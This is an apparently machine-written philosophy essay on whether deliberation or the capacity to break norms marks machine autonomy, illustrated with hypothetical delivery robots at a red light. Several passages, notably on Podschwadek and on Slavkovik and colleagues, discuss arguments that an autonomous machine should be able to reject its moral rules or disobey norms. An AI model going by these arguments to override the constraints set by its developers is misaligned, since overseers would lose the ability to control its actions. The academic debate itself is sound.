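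On this view, most of the deliberation happens well before the act. When the next rude email arrives, the woman leaves it unanswered. Someone who watched her for a minute would see no sign of thought, and would have to know about her policy to understand why she did nothing. The policy, which may be years old, connects her deliberation with her conduct.

David Velleman, another philosopher of action, worries that explaining action by beliefs and desires leaves out the agent, since a person can disown any particular motive. He proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. The encyclopedia cites Alfred Mele's reply that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. Mele's point also applies to machines. If anything deliberates at the crossing, it is the robot, and an engineer would be mistaken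 to look inside it for a separate component that is the "real" chooser.

Searle (2001) locates rational agency in what he calls "the gap". *Searle's Rationality in Action* (2014), a commentary on his book, quotes the definition: we do not normally experience the stages of our deliberations and voluntary actions as causally sufficient for the next stage. A diner may have excellent reasons to order the fish and still feel that she has to make the choice herself. Searle contrasts this with an addict in the grip of a craving, whose desire directly causes the act. He adds that only a self that is more than a bundle of experiences can cross the gap.

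In *Rationality in action*, a symposium on the book, Leo Zaibert finds some obscurity in Searle's treatment of the gap and takes up his claim that actions without one are irrational. P's estimates completely settle its choice, so it has no gap, yet there is nothing irrational about its taking the quicker option. Searle would presumably reply that P does not act in his sense, since he has long denied that running a program is enough for having a mind. That reply would be consistent, but it would make the gap useless as evidence about machines, because his judgment of P would rest on his theory of mind.

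The gap is also a feature of how deciding feels, and people may presume that alternatives are open when they are not, as Kapitan's definition allows. An absence of sufficient reasons is not valuable by itself. For example, a random number, rather than anything about the traffic or the parcel, determines whether robot C crosses on red.

The neurologist Jason Brown comes closest to treating time itself as the marker of autonomy. In *Autonomy and Agent Causation* (1996), he suggests that an agent's autonomy may depend on a duration that spans the developing action. In his account, agent causation involves a feeling of spontaneity and a delay between cause and effect. During this delay, one mental state replaces another until the original intention has used up its conceptual content and become movement. Brown calls the duration "virtual", so he probably does not mean a measurable interval.

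### Whether the length of deliberation matters

If deliberation is a sign of autonomy, longer deliberation is plausibly a stronger sign, but "longer" can refer to seconds, to computing steps, to how far ahead the agent looks, or to how far its action depends on something other than the present stimulus. A machine can easily rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

Suppose P needs 40 million computing steps to compare its routes. This takes 0.2 seconds on a chip that performs 200 million steps a second, and 2 seconds on a chip that performs 20 million. Both versions consider the same options, give them the same scores and wait for the light, so the slower robot is no more autonomous. If delay alone added autonomy, the manufacturer could make P more autonomous by fitting a slower chip, or R more autonomous by programming it to pause before it stopped.

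Delay is better evidence of deliberation in people than in machines. One person's brain doesn't run ten times faster than another's, so someone who takes longer over a choice has often considered more. Waiting overnight also gives people time to calm down and learn new facts. P gains nothing from its extra 1.8 seconds unless it uses them. Its operator might use them to press the stop button, but that would increase the operator's control over P.

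The example of the two chips does not refute Brown if his virtual duration is a matter of experience rather than clock time, but it shows that nobody can apply his idea to a robot by timing the robot. He would first have to explain what a virtual duration is in a machine and how anyone could tell whether a machine had one.

Counting computing steps removes the difference between the chips, but it favors inefficient programs. A chess program that considers 30 moves in each position and looks four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, must score 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions if it examines every line. A standard method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the result. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to score only 30² + 30² − 1, or 1,799, of those positions, and the move it chooses is exactly as good. Without pruning, the program scores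 about 450 times as many positions but has no better grounds for its choice.

Depth of look-ahead is more promising, because it can reveal a fact that gives an agent good reason to act differently. Suppose the light at a second crossing will delay P another 60 seconds, and the footbridge avoids both crossings. If P looks only as far as the first light, it compares 90 seconds for waiting with 120 for the footbridge, and waits. If it looks past the second, it finds that waiting at both would take 150 seconds and uses the footbridge.

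Greater depth, though, only makes P better at pursuing the goal it already has. A chess program can search twenty moves ahead without ever evaluating whether to let a beginner win. Someone who keeps a promise because she promised may hardly look ahead at all, yet few people would think her less self-governing than a colleague who calculates the consequences for the next ten years.

Independence from the present stimulus is closer to what Korsgaard means when she describes an impulse that no longer dominates the person. A purely reactive agent such as a thermostat has none. A musical box has a great deal, because it plays the same tune whatever is happening in the room, and so does robot C, but neither has stepped back from anything. For Korsgaard, the impulse is present, perhaps strongly, and what the person does about it depends on what they think of it. That dependence either exists for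 a given choice or does not, and a longer process cannot create it.

Some evidence from human volunteers supports the same conclusion. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose repeatedly between two options by squeezing one of two handgrips. In some trials the options differed in one respect, which made the choice easy, and in others they differed in two, which made it harder. Good choices in these trials earned money. In a third kind of trial, the choice was arbitrary and earned nothing.

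The researchers measured volition, roughly how far an action is willed, in four ways. They asked participants how willed their actions felt, recorded the slow build-up of brain activity before the movement, measured how hard people squeezed, and had them estimate the time between the action and its result, which people tend to experience as shorter when they have acted voluntarily. They expected harder deliberation to raise every measure except the brain signal. Instead they found evidence that easy and hard choices were alike on these measures. When the choice was rewarded, however, participants felt more volition, squeezed harder and showed a stronger brain signal, though the results for estimated time were mostly inconclusive.

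Pech and colleagues conclude that a meaningful goal makes an action more volitional, but that more complex deliberation does not. This is limited evidence about autonomy, because weighing two features instead of one adds only a little deliberation, and the experimenters set the goal of earning money. The brain signal is also a disputed measure. In an earlier experiment that Pech and colleagues describe, on choices between charities, the signal was absent or much weaker before meaningful choices, the opposite of their own result.

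### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder object that deliberation cannot be what makes it possible to act for reasons, because deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. A patient thinks carefully about an operation because the decision matters, and stops when more thought would be pointless. If every action done for a reason had to follow deliberation about whether to do it, the patient would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate about the operation. That deliberation would require an earlier one, and so on without end, so she could never begin. Since people do act for reasons, some of those actions must come about without prior deliberation.

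Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, lends some support to this argument's starting point by treating deciding as a mental action in its own right, because a person can form, revise or withhold an intention without moving. An opponent could accept this but deny that every such action is done for a reason. Deliberation may sometimes just start, as a cough does. But if a person's deliberations merely happened to her, it would be odd to think that she takes control through them.

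Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a tool. A summary of their book *In Praise of Desire* from CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, describes reason as the ability to perform mental actions that help us settle what to think or do, and says that desire motivates those actions too. Richard Holton, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sees some merit in the regress argument but finds it "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are hard to establish and their opponents have several defences.

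Korsgaard's defence, in later work, is that acting at all involves following certain principles, such as taking the means to one's ends. Nobody has to reflect on whether to adopt these principles before acting, so the series stops. But this defence seems to concede too much. If following a principle requires reflection, the series starts again, and if it does not, then people can guide themselves without reflecting, and it is hard to see why they should have to reflect before acting on an ordinary reason such as thirst.

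She still has a serious reason for demanding reflection. In a 1997 article she imagines a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. Reconditioning him to put the coin in a drinks machine would correct his behaviour without making him any more rational. P is rather like the reconditioned man, because it does the sensible thing only because its designers made it do so. A critic of the deliberation view still has to explain what P lacks.

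If P had to spend 2 seconds deliberating about whether to deliberate, another 2 seconds on whether to do that, and so on, it would never leave the kerb. P avoids this regress because its program starts the comparison at every red light. More elaborate agents avoid it in a similar way, using Bratman's filter or Russell and Wefald's formula for valuing thought to determine when to deliberate. Both are quick checks that are not themselves deliberations.

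Peter Railton has also raised the regress objection against Korsgaard, and has drawn attention to fluent, skilled action. An experienced driver eases off the accelerator when the road looks icy, and may do so before she can say why. She is responding to a reason, since she would not have slowed down on a dry road, but she has not compared slowing down with any alternative. Much of what people do best is like this, and stopping to deliberate would often make them worse at it. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* holds that people might respond to the justifying force of a reason without judging it to be one. According to the paper, this position requires the controversial view that what it is to be a reason can be explained in other terms.

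A defender of deliberation can reply that the driver's skill comes from earlier thought, such as working out in lessons how to handle a skid. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, is a similar case. Its makers trained a network to reproduce the choices of a slower search, so the network can produce in a single pass a move that once took thousands of comparisons to find. But if past deliberation is enough, robot R might deserve some credit too, because its designers presumably thought hard about red lights. The defender therefore has to require that the earlier deliberation was the agent's own. Even then, the reply does not explain skills such as speaking grammatically, which children learn without ever deliberating about grammar.

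Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" points to cases where deliberating would be a fault even if it took no time. A man can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If he reasons that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, he has had one thought too many. She might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. Frankfurt later went further, saying that in such an emergency any thought at all would be one too many.

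Williams aimed his example at moral theories that require people to be impartial, so it does not show that reflection is unnecessary for self-government. Korsgaard can accommodate it fairly well. She thinks that reasons express a person's "practical identity", the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' confidences without needing a separate thought that she ought to, because keeping them is part of being a psychiatrist. Similarly, the man who dives in for his wife may be expressing an identity he made for himself long ago. This account places any deliberation before the moment of action, though, and he may never have deliberated about loving her.

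Huckleberry Finn is the most awkward case, because he does deliberate. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience tells him that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off to do it, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't, and tells them the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and in the inverse case the action is better than the judgement. Arpaly (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, makes the general point that there are good people with bad principles.

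On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, Huck deserves praise because he acts on a desire that everybody be treated with respect, even though he would not describe it that way. Holton points out that if Huck simply never handed a friend to the authorities, whatever the friend had done, he would deserve no praise on their account, and perhaps some blame for indifference to the consequences.

A defender of deliberation could also reply that acting well and governing oneself are different achievements, and that Huck may manage the first without the second. His guilt even fits Korsgaard's description of someone who accepts the authority of reflection but fails to obey it. The reply is fair, but it commits the defender to saying that Huck would have been more autonomous if he had handed Jim over because of principles he had absorbed from a slave-owning town. Huck's friendship with Jim seems more his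 own than those principles do.

### The capacity to deliberate when it is needed

A natural retreat is that autonomy requires only the capacity to deliberate when deliberation is needed. This fits Korsgaard's remark that she is describing the structure of the mind, not the habit of being thoughtful. It also answers several objections. The driver need not deliberate about the ice as long as she would have started thinking had the brakes felt wrong. The husband can dive straight in, provided he would have hesitated if reaching his wife had meant pushing a child under. The regress never begins, because an agent can have the capacity to deliberate without having used it beforehand.

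Claims about unused capacities are hard to verify. Many researchers treat the capacity to stop oneself from acting as a key marker of self-control. The neuroscientist Haggard (2019) notes that this capacity makes every action voluntary in a weak sense, since a person who could have held back could have done otherwise. But behavioural scientists start from what somebody did, and they have trouble with claims about what that person could have done. An experimenter cannot return a driver to the same icy bend with the same memories and change only the feel of the brakes.

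An experimenter can test whether a robot is able to deliberate when needed. Suppose robot H behaves like R at ordinary red lights but also has P's planner and a monitor that calls on the planner when a light seems stuck. Engineers could run H through 100 crossings, 10 of them with a broken light. If the planner took over at 9 of the broken lights and only 3 of the 90 working ones, H would have a real capacity to deliberate when needed. If it took over at only 1 of the broken lights, H would have a planner but could hardly ever use it. The two versions would look much the same at most working lights, where both would stand still.

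Deliberating "when needed" also requires a standard for when it is needed. H's designers chose what counts as a stuck light, perhaps three minutes on red, and H cannot question that choice. If an ambulance were waiting behind H to cross, H would not treat that as a reason to think. People also get much of their sense of when to stop and think from parents and teachers, but they can come to believe that they think too little about some things, and change.

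The most defensible version of the view therefore has three requirements. The agent must be able to compare courses of action, including abandoning its current aims. Something in it must prompt it to use this ability when its ordinary responses are likely to go wrong. Its conclusions must also be able to change what it does. The view doesn't require deliberation to last any minimum time. The experienced driver meets all three requirements. Frankfurt's unwilling addict meets the first two but fails the third where the drug is concerned, which seems to describe his trouble correctly. P and H fail the first, because neither can consider whether to deliver the medicine.

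Even this version does not make deliberation necessary for acting as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who hold that an agent may start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. If they are right, some of what an agent originates owes nothing to reflection, although one can doubt whether an action done for no reason shows much self-government. Huck's case is harder to dismiss, because he met the demands in general and used his capacity when the occasion called for it, yet his unreflective response to Jim was better than his conclusion. Explaining why requires saying which of his responses were really his, and the three demands do not settle that.

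The same difficulty would arise if the makers of P let it review its aims. Before each trip, the new P might weigh the patient's need against the danger to people on the pavement, and sometimes decide to stay at the depot. It would then meet all three demands. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, considers this kind of reflective self-modification important to autonomy. But the new P would judge its aims by scores that its makers had written. If they doubled the score for the patient's need, it would set out on trips that it had refused the day before.

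## The view that the capacity to violate norms marks autonomy

The redesigned P can refuse a trip, but only when its makers' scores favour refusing. Another approach is to look for autonomy in how a machine responds to other people's rules. If P's designers have removed crossing on red from its options, its obedience at the light is their doing. A machine that recognises the rule, could break it and follows it anyway seems to have some part in its own obedience.

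Robot C lacks this capacity because it can cross on red but recognises no rule against doing so. Recognising the rule is not enough either, since a program could store the whole highway code and still be unable to break it.

### Norms as limits and norms as information

Engineers can build a norm into an agent as a limit, so that the agent never considers a forbidden action, or store it as information that the agent takes into account when it decides. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000) proposed the second kind of design in *Deliberate Normative Agents*. Their agent can learn of a norm from others, decide whether to adopt it, and use an adopted norm as a "meta-goal", a goal about how it makes decisions. For example, a norm against night deliveries might stop the agent from forming the goal of delivering at midnight, or might only count against a midnight plan when the agent compares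 plans.

The agent may also break a norm. Castelfranchi and colleagues claimed that "intelligent" violation can be useful, but they did not say how the agent should decide when to break one. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) note in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* that the design lists the decisions such an agent must make but gives no concrete mechanism for making them.

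In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues give further reasons not to build norms into agents. A change in circumstances can make a norm obsolete, and an agent may meet others that follow different norms. They also reject using norms as a simple filter on an agent's goals, because the agent would then obey whenever it could, and they want obedience to result from a decision. In one of their examples, an academic department has a norm that staff attend the weekly seminar, but someone has an obligation to make a telephone call at the same time. That person has to break one of the two rules, and a filter provides no way to choose which.

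López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, accept that norms exist partly to prevent conflicts between agents, but argue that norms also cause conflicts. A norm may conflict with an agent's own goals or with another norm of the same society, and an agent that belongs to two societies may face incompatible demands. They conclude that an agent able to make its own decisions about norms must be able to violate them.

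Limits can also restrict an agent more than the norm does. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, criticize designs that do this by removing whole plans to enforce a norm. Their example is software that helps an emergency team during a flood, under a norm against evacuating people into unsafe areas. Deleting the evacuation plan would enforce the norm but would also stop the team from moving people to safe areas. Their agent rules out only the unsafe destinations, and it can break norms selectively if it has no other way to achieve its goal.

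These arguments mostly show that the capacity to violate norms is useful. A robot that can break a rule gets stuck less often, which increases its operational autonomy, but it may still have no view of its own about the rule.

Criado and colleagues come closer to the question of self-government when they ask who decides. They imagine software that plans a driver's route and speed. If it treats traffic norms as limits, it may find no route that meets all the driver's requirements. The driver could instead set how willing the software should be to break each norm, but they point out that the driver would then still be making the decisions. They want the software to weigh norms much as its user would, so they have it consider self-interest, the threat of punishment, and counterparts of emotions such as shame. N does badly by this standard because its designers decided how much the traffic rule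 should count, just as the driver does with the settings.

### How a norm-aware agent decides

A norm-aware BDI agent adds a step to the usual cycle, in which it compares its goals with the norms that apply to it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, describe this step in enough detail to program it. An organisation sends the agent an obligation, with a deadline and a sanction for missing it, or a prohibition with a sanction for breaking it. The agent turns each obligation into a goal, whose priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction. It then decides which plans to carry out:

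1. It ranks its plans by priority, mixing those that serve its own goals with those that would meet its obligations.
2. Starting at the top, it checks whether it can finish each plan on time without making a plan it has already accepted late.
3. It also checks whether the plan would break a prohibition that has a higher priority than the plan.
4. It accepts a plan that passes both checks and drops one that fails either.

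Alechina and colleagues use the example of an academic who has agreed to review papers when a family emergency arises. The emergency has the highest priority and will take the next five hours. A review for a major conference needs three hours and is due in six, while a less important review for a workshop needs two hours and is due in eight. The agent puts the emergency first. It then cannot finish the conference review until hour eight, so it drops that review and accepts the sanction, which may be blacklisting by the conference. It can still finish the workshop review by hour seven, so it keeps that obligation even though it has broken a more important one.

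An agent's order of priorities gives it something like a character. Alechina and colleagues call an agent "social" if it ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and "selfish" if it does the reverse. Because the agent ranks priorities rather than adding them up, no number of minor obligations can outweigh one major goal. Alechina and colleagues chose ranking because finding the best set of plans by adding up values can take an impractical amount of computing.

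N does add up values. Suppose its designers now measure everything in penalty points, so that a delay can count for more when the medicine is urgent. Crossing on red adds 10 points and causes no delay. On a routine delivery, waiting for the light adds 4 points for lateness, and the footbridge, which takes a third longer, adds about 5. N waits because 4 is the lowest total. On an urgent delivery, waiting adds 25 points and the footbridge about 33, so N crosses on red.

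N therefore breaks the rule whenever every lawful option carries a penalty above 10. If its designers raised the penalty for crossing on red to 1,000, N would probably never cross on red in ordinary service, and a bystander could not tell it from P. The two robots would still differ, because a lateness penalty of 1,200 would make N cross, while P would not cross whatever the penalty.

The sceptic's complaint was that N only adds a penalty to a sum. A calculation that Dignum and colleagues discuss makes the complaint more precise. From a purely self-interested point of view, an agent should keep an obligation when

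chance of being caught × size of the punishment > cost of complying

If the fine for crossing on red were 40 points and the police caught one offender in four, the expected fine would be 10. N's calculation would give the same result as before, but the 10 would represent the risk of a fine rather than anything wrong with crossing. If the police then removed their camera, the chance of being caught would fall to zero. An N that counted only expected fines would cross on every delivery, while an N whose penalty stood for the rule itself would still wait when the penalty for lateness was only 4.

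An experimenter could therefore find out which kind of penalty N has. Alechina and colleagues state that their agents comply to avoid sanctions. Dignum and colleagues think people usually have another reason to comply, because a decent society has a norm that its members should meet their obligations.

### From praise to the option of acting immorally

Even an N that ignored fines could not ask whether 10 was the right penalty. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a fully autonomous moral agent must be able to question its rules in this way, and that it will then also have the option of acting immorally. He begins with a proposal by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser that people who build artificial moral agents should ultimately aim to build a morally praiseworthy one. His argument has four steps:

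1. We praise an agent for doing right only if we can assume that it could have acted differently, for instance by saving itself instead of helping someone.
2. The agent must also endorse the moral rule, which means treating it as a reason in itself and not as a way to avoid punishment.
3. An agent that can endorse a rule after reflecting on it can also reject it.
4. A praiseworthy machine must therefore be able to decide to act immorally.

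Podschwadek illustrates endorsement with MU14, an imaginary maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a bad-tempered and slightly drunk colleague, is blocking a doorway, and the robot has a taser. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway. It also believes that tasering him would be morally wrong. Its restraint is an endorsement of the rule because it has a third belief, that it is right to accept the second as a guide to action. If MU14 held back only because it feared that someone would dismantle it, it would treat Frank just as well but deserve no praise.

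N has rough counterparts of the lower two beliefs, since it estimates how much time crossing would save and represents crossing as something it ought not to do. It has no counterpart of the third. On Podschwadek's account, N can therefore violate a norm without being morally autonomous, so the capacity to violate norms is not sufficient for autonomy.

Podschwadek thinks that a machine like MU14 might soon find reasons to reject some of its rules. An intelligent machine could notice that moral rules conflict with one another and leave many situations uncovered. It might respond by improving the rules, giving more weight to other considerations when they conflict with morality, or abandoning morality altogether. A manufacturer might prevent this by making the machine unable to question its moral rules, but he says such a machine would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good.

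Podschwadek answers two objections. The first is that the laws of physics may determine everything MU14 does. He replies that, if so, they may also determine its endorsement of a rule, and our practice of praising and blaming can continue as before. The second is that people rarely examine their beliefs in three layers. He agrees that we mostly act from habit, but holds that we could question our habits and change them.

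A more serious difficulty is that an agent may be able to endorse a rule without being able to reject it. A mathematician who checks a sound proof accepts it for good reasons, and would have rejected it if she had found a mistake. But she may be unable to reject it while seeing clearly that it is sound. Similarly, an agent might be able to examine the rule against torturing people for fun, yet be unable to conclude that it should be dropped.

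Podschwadek could reply that moral rules, unlike proofs, have gaps and conflicts. This supports the claim that a thoughtful machine could reject some of its rules, but gives less support to the stronger claim that it could choose to do what it saw was plainly wrong.

### Whether a principle binds only those who can violate it

Many people find it natural to think that a principle can bind an agent only if the agent can violate it. We do not tell a stone that it ought to fall, because it cannot do otherwise. Korsgaard used this idea in a 1997 article to criticise a theory of reasons descended from David Hume. Suppose the theory identifies a person's ends with whatever he pursues most strongly. If a man says he wants to get fit but spends every evening on the sofa, the theory implies that his end was comfort all along. He can never fail to pursue his ends, so the principle that he ought to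 take the means to them gives him no guidance.

In 2004, the philosopher Douglas Lavin distinguished two readings of this idea. On the weaker reading, a principle applies to an agent only if something would count as the agent's violating it. On the stronger reading, the agent must also be able to violate it. The man on the sofa illustrates why the weaker requirement is plausible, since a principle is empty if nothing would count as violating it. Lavin doubted that such considerations establish the stronger requirement.

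Crossing on red would clearly violate the traffic rule, so the rule satisfies the weaker requirement. P fails the stronger requirement because its designers have left it no way to cross. Anyone who thinks that the rule cannot bind P for this reason has to argue for the stronger reading. A simpler explanation of why P seems not to be following a rule is that P does not represent the rule at all. That would still be true if its designers restored the option of crossing without attaching a norm to it.

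### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents among machines. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because of how its designers built it and has no understanding of good and bad, while an explicit ethical agent reasons about what is ethical. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, connect this distinction to the capacity to violate norms. They say that an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. An explicit ethical agent can evaluate actions for itself and may sometimes break a rule for a more important aim, as when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident.

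They part from Moor over how to tell the two apart. Moor looked at a machine's internal reasoning, which they consider too complicated and opaque to inspect, so they want a test that an outside observer can apply. They also distrust a machine's own account of its reasons, because different ethical theories can recommend the same action and a machine could offer a justification that had nothing to do with what it did. Their test says that a machine is an explicit ethical agent in a given situation if it meets two conditions:

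- **Condition I:** some theory identifies certain actions as ethical, partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any other known theory.
- **Condition II:** nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

One of their examples is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and stairs. If engineers can prove that the robot will never push the child down the stairs, it is an implicit ethical agent. If the best theory of its behaviour is that it generally avoids harming toddlers, but no such proof is possible, it may be an explicit ethical agent. A learning program whose behaviour fits no ethical theory fails condition I, however unpredictable it is.

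Condition II requires autonomy, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe as unpredictability of behaviour. They say that an explicit ethical agent must not be completely predictable and controlled, even in principle. N is a good test of this requirement, because anyone who knows its penalty and its costs can calculate in advance when it will break the rule. They discuss a very similar machine, which receives a table of numbers for possible outcomes and calculates the best action, and classify it as only implicitly ethical.

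This seems to conflict with their claim that an implicit ethical agent cannot violate the expectation it meets, because N violates the traffic rule on every urgent delivery. They could answer that N is implicit with respect to a different expectation, that it will keep its total cost as low as possible, and that it cannot violate this one. That answer is consistent, but it means that N's capacity to break the traffic rule contributes nothing to its autonomy.

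Suppose, however, that a traffic officer who has never seen N's program watches it at 20 red lights. It waits at 14 of them and crosses at the six where its medicine is urgent. The officer can best explain this by supposing that N avoids crossing on red but sometimes makes exceptions. She cannot guarantee what it will do next, so for her it meets both conditions. N's engineer can guarantee what it will do, so for him it fails condition II. If he gave the officer a copy of the program, N would stop being an explicit ethical agent for her too, even though N itself had not changed.

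The engineer could also make N less predictable to himself. If N drew its penalty at random between 5 and 15 at each light, with every value equally likely, and lawful options cost at least 12, it would cross 70 per cent of the time. Nobody could then guarantee what N would do, but it would be no better at thinking about the rule. This suggests that unpredictability is at most indirect evidence of the kind of autonomy condition II is meant to capture. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues partly allow for this. They say elsewhere that an inability to predict or control a machine is "evidence of autonomy", and that such evidence will usually be enough for legal purposes.

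### The formal model applied to the robots

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also define the two kinds of agent mathematically. They leave autonomy itself undefined and concentrate on whether a machine sorts its options by their ethical qualities. The model has these parts:

- A is the set of options open to the machine.
- Gβ is the set of options that we, the observers, regard as permitted, and x ∼β y means that we regard x and y as ethically equivalent.
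- Gα and ∼α are the same things from the machine's point of view or, in practice, its developer's.
- D is the set of options that would be evidence of a malfunction. (They call it C, but robot C already has that letter.)

They assume that any option equivalent by our standard to a permitted one is also permitted, and that no permitted option is in D. A machine is then implicitly ethical if all the options in Gα are equivalent by our standard, A \ Gα = D, and Gα ⊆ Gβ. This means that the machine treats as permitted only options that we permit, and that doing anything else would show it was broken.

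A machine is explicitly ethical if it meets three other requirements:

- if x is in Gα and x ∼β y, then y is in Gα;
- if x is in Gβ and x ∼α y, then y is in Gβ;
- (A \ Gβ) \ D is not empty.

The first two requirements make the machine's sorting of its options consistent with ours. The last requires that the machine can do something forbidden without being broken, which is the capacity to violate norms in mathematical form. No machine can be both implicit and explicit in the same situation, because if it is implicit, every option we forbid is also outside Gα and therefore in D, which leaves no option that could satisfy the last requirement.

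Suppose we permit both waiting and using the footbridge, treat the two as equivalent, and forbid crossing on red. The model then classifies three of the robots as follows.

| Robot | Options it treats as permitted | Would crossing show a malfunction? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Waiting, footbridge | Yes | Implicit |
| N, routine delivery | Waiting, footbridge | Yes | Implicit |
| N, urgent delivery | Waiting, footbridge | No | Explicit |
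| C | None | No | Explicit |

N changes category between deliveries. When the penalty for lateness is 4, N would cross only if its program had gone wrong, but when the penalty is 25, N crosses when its program is working properly. The model therefore classifies N as an explicit ethical agent at exactly the lights where it breaks the rule, which conflicts with what Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say about machines that calculate from a table.

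The result for robot C is worse, because a robot that in effect tosses a coin counts as explicitly ethical. If nobody can extract any sorting of options from a machine, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that ∼α is the same as ∼β and that Gα is empty. The first two requirements then hold automatically, and C meets the third because its makers built it to cross half the time. Condition I is supposed to exclude such machines, and the model could exclude C by requiring Gα to contain at least one option. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe their definitions as preliminary.

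In a later paper, *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues hold that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey the norms of its environment. They define disobedience as intentional violation, which rules out robot C. They divide it into direct violation, justified exception, civil disobedience and trolling.

### Autonomy without the power to do wrong

Kant would have rejected the view that the capacity to violate norms marks autonomy. In 1785 he described a "holy will", such as God's, which by its nature always wills what the moral law requires. Human beings experience the law as a command because they have desires that conflict with it. A holy will has no such desires, so Kant thought that "ought" does not apply to it. Yet he wrote that its principles necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy. In a later work he refused to define freedom as the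 power to choose for or against the moral law, and called the possibility of departing from the law an inability.

If Kant is right, autonomy does not require the capacity to do wrong, and people have that capacity because they are imperfect. A defender of the violation view might reply that a marker only needs to work for beings that exist, and that no holy wills, which cannot do wrong, exist. Among people, the abilities to govern oneself and to do wrong seem to go together. But engineers can build machines with combinations of abilities that no person has, so a marker that is reliable for people may fail for machines.

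The contemporary philosopher Susan Wolf reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to perfect beings. She argues that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On her view, someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done right, but someone who does right for the right reasons can deserve praise even if she could not have done wrong. For example, people praise a friend when they say she is so honest that she cannot tell a lie.

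Wolf also imagines two women who swim equally well, and who each see a child drowning and dive in at once. One could have ignored the child, while the other understood the reasons for helping so well that she could not have. It would be strange to give the second woman less credit. If Wolf is right, Podschwadek's first step is false, because an agent can deserve praise when it could not have acted differently.

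Her subject is responsibility, however, and she uses "autonomy" in an unusual way. Her 1990 book opposes what she calls the "Autonomy View", that a responsible agent must also be able to act against reason. She asks why anyone would want that ability. Her argument therefore supports autonomy without the power to do wrong only if autonomy means governing oneself by reasons.

Wolf's view does not support P's manufacturer. The swimmer cannot ignore the child because she understands why the child matters, whereas P cannot cross because its designers deleted the option. P would keep waiting even if a child were drowning on the far side of the road. It therefore lacks the ability Wolf requires, to do right for the right reasons.

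Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply Kantian ideas directly to machines. They argue that autonomous actions cannot be unethical:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it. A mosquito's bite and a person's hiccup have causes, but neither has this second kind of explanation.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
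4. An unethical piece of behaviour therefore has no coherent reasons behind it, so it is not an autonomous action.

The third step depends on what Hooker and Kim call the generalization principle. Agents must be able to believe rationally that their reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. Suppose someone lies simply because it is convenient to deceive people. If everyone lied for that reason, nobody would believe the lies, so the reason for lying would no longer make sense. Hooker and Kim contrast this with the office workers in Amsterdam who told the police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid revealing the hiding place, and they would have achieved this even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

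They apply the same principle to a driverless ambulance that uses its siren to save time when its patient is in no danger. If every ambulance did so, other drivers would start to ignore sirens and nobody would save time. A programmer cannot escape this conclusion by writing a separate rule for each street and hour of the day, because the real reason behind all the rules is to go faster.

Together, the second and third steps set a high standard for what counts as an explanation. Suppose a thief takes a phone because he wants it and thinks nobody is watching. Perhaps he could not want everyone to act on such reasons, but they explain very well why he took it. Hooker and Kim say that an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing as long as they are coherent, but by their standard of coherence, ordinary selfish reasons do not explain an action at all.

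Their conclusion also makes blame hard to understand. They say that unethical behaviour in general is not an exercise of agency. If so, it is unclear why we should hold a thief responsible for a theft any more than for a hiccup. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar problem for Kant in the nineteenth century.

The title's claim about machines needs the further assumption that a machine's makers can ensure it always uses its capability for autonomous action. Hooker and Kim count people as agents because they are capable of autonomous action, but people sometimes behave unethically. A machine with the same capability could also fail to use it, and so could do wrong even if every autonomous action is ethical.

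N's violation might pass Hooker and Kim's test. N crosses on red because it is carrying urgent medicine and the road is empty. If everyone with that reason did the same, they would still arrive sooner, and drivers would have no cause to ignore traffic lights in general. But Hooker and Kim would not call N autonomous, because on their view an autonomous machine has to produce and test its own reasons, and N only follows a formula that its designers wrote.

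### What the two sides mean by capacity

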